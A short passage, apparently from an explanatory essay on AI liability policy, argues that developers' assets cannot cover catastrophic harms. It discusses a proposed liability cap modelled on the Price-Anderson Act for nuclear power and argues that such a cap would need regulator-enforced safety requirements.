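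Even the richest developer, like the subsidiary, could pay for only a small part of the largest harms. A developer with $20 billion could cover 1 percent of a $2 trillion catastrophe, the same share that a subsidiary with $10 million could cover of $1 billion in damage. Much of a developer's value is also in its share price, which could collapse after a disaster, when the victims need to be paid. Making the parent company liable can't solve this, because the parent doesn't have enough money either.

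*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with nuclear power, where damage could also exceed what the whole industry can pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps US nuclear operators' liability for radiological damage at the most insurance the industry can get. The cap helps victims receive money quickly but, as the paper points out, does not limit the harm itself. Kierans and colleagues suggest a similar cap could persuade AI developers to adopt rigorous safety standards and document how they manage risks.

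Such a trade would need strong inspections. A liability cap has the same effect on incentives as a lack of assets, because the developer doesn't pay for harm above it. If insurers would cover a developer for only $10 billion, the threat of damages would do little to prevent a $2 trillion disaster. Preventing one would depend on safety requirements that a regulator can enforce before the harm happens, whether or not the developer could pay for it.
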